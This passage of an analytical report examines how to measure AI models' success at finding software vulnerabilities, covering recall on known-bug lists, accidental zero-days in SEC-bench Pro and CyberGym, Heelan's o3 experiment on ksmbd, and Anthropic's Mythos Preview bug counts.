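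The estimate of 4,900 is almost certainly too low, because a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol made 6,675 reports. At the validity rates that Paina and colleagues found for comparable models, about 6,000 of those would be real, unless many were duplicates. The estimate of 36,500 could be too high, because agents and maintainers tend to look for different bugs, which reduces the overlap between their finds. A true total may not be a useful idea, because Paina and colleagues' results fit a statistical model with a stable core of common finds and an unlimited supply of rare ones.

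They also provide direct evidence that different models find the same bugs easy. Other models found 5% of the listed bugs that none of nine Luna runs had found, and 87% of those that all nine had found. If the other models had found bugs at random within each category, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

Scoring against known bugs is still useful for comparing models on the work that maintainers choose to do. But a model's recall on the list of known bugs isn't its detection probability for all bugs, and one minus its precision isn't its share of false alarms. Paina and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor of which bugs maintainers would fix over the next five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47%, because the list covers just 18 months. The list also contains errors, and they rejected 12 of the 100 entries they checked by hand.

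PROBE also shows that one attempt is hard to define on a large project. When Luna audited each project in a single session, it made 65 reports in total and found 0.9% of the listed bugs. Paina and colleagues then split the audits of the 20 projects into 740 smaller sessions, each focused on a few files, and recall rose to 7.6%. Both set-ups search every project once, so either could count as one attempt per project. Researchers who report pass@k for real software therefore need to state how much code each attempt covers, as well as k.

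### Zero-days found by accident

Some zero-day counts have no usable denominator. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) tested six combinations of model and agent on 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and two browser engines, Google's V8 and Mozilla's SpiderMonkey. It also found two zero-days in V8 and a SpiderMonkey bug that someone had already reported. Google paid $20,000 for one of the V8 bugs.

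Dividing the two zero-days by 344 wouldn't give a discovery rate, because the agents were looking for other bugs in old versions, and the prompt named the source files and the type of bug. An agent could find a zero-day only by missing its target and hitting a different bug that still existed in the latest version. Six configurations ran on the benchmark's 103 V8 cases, which are all versions of one program, for a total of 618 runs. Two finds in 618 runs would be 0.3% per run, but those runs weren't a sample of any population a reader would want to describe. Lee and colleagues rightly report the finds as counts.

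CyberGym's nine accidental zero-days have the same limitation. They were found among 759 inputs that crashed a program even after the fix for the intended bug. Only 35 still crashed the latest version, and those 35 triggered nine distinct zero-days. Counting crashes on the older versions would have greatly inflated the total, mostly with bugs that were already gone from the latest version.

The rule for confirming a bug matters just as much when the target is known. Lee and colleagues compared several rules on the same runs. For the 103 V8 cases, the numbers of successes were:

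| Rule | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash in the vulnerable version | 58 | 42 | 42 |
| Crash before the fix, clean exit after it | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Crash from the intended bug, after manual review | 49 | 36 | 23 |

The first rule gives GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 the same score, although Opus hit the intended bug far less often. The second rule, which is close to CyberGym's, rejects most of GPT-5.5's valid successes because the fixed version often ended with another error. An evaluator of zero-days can't apply the second rule, since no fixed version exists yet. Usually a person has to find the cause of the crash, check that nobody has reported it, and ask the maintainers whether they agree.

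### Code chosen because it looked suspicious

Searches for real vulnerabilities usually start where somebody expects to find one. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found a bug there by hand. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, enough to understand that bug, and told it what type of bug to look for.

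In 100 runs, o3 found the bug eight times. It reported no bug in 66 runs, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. These counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs contained more than one report. The code was known to contain the bug, so the 8% is a detection probability. The unbiased formula gives a pass@10 of 58%.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering all of the module's command handlers. The success rate on the known bug fell to 1 in 100, so pass@10 fell to 10%. But the other reports included a zero-day he hadn't known about, of the same type as the known bug and involving the same piece of data. The sample was one module, which he chose after finding bugs in it himself, so it provides almost no information about how often o3 would find a zero-day in other kernel code. Confirming bugs also took a lot of work, since he had no automatic judge and estimated about 50 useless reports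 for every good one.

Anthropic used a more systematic method to choose where Mythos Preview would look for bugs. According to Carlini and colleagues, they first had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. They then started agents on the highest-rated files and worked down the list.

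Searching only the files that a model rates as most suspicious is a sensible way to find bugs. Suppose a project has 1,000 files and the model rates 100 of them as most suspicious. On average, one run per file would find a bug in 10 of those 100 and in 4.5 of the other 900. Searching only the suspicious files would find 69% of the bugs that a full search would find, with a tenth of the runs. But the discovery rate in those files is 10%, compared with 1.45% for the whole project, so applying the 10% rate to all 1,000 files would predict 100 finds instead of 14.5.

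To estimate the project's rate as well, the evaluator could search 100 files chosen at random from the other 900 and give each a weight of nine. The estimate would be right on average, though about 61% of such samples would contain no find. Searching the random files would also test whether the ratings are any good, which searching only the top-rated files can't do.

Estimates of the cost per find can contain a similar error. Anthropic ran its agents about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000 and made several dozen finds. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means 40, the average cost per find was under $500.

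By May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives counts at several stages of confirmation:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |

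That is up to 23 candidates per project, about 450 times GPT-5's 0.05 confirmed zero-days per project in CyberGym. Mythos Preview is a much stronger model, but the ratio doesn't measure how much stronger, because it compares unconfirmed candidates with confirmed bugs and because the two searches covered different projects and probably used different numbers of runs per project.

Reviewers checked 1,752 reports and confirmed 90.6% as real. Anthropic applies the share that were both real and severe, 62.4%, to all 6,202 reports and expects nearly 3,900 severe bugs. This estimate is sound only if the checked reports resemble the rest. In April, Carlini and colleagues described sending the most severe bugs to human reviewers first. If the reviewers kept to that order, the unchecked reports are probably less severe, which would make 3,900 too high.

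In April, reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of 198 of the model's severity ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, in a set of 27 findings, 14 had the wrong severity, and 13 of those were rated too high. The model's ratings may also have become less reliable as the search widened, or the early checks may have been unrepresentative.
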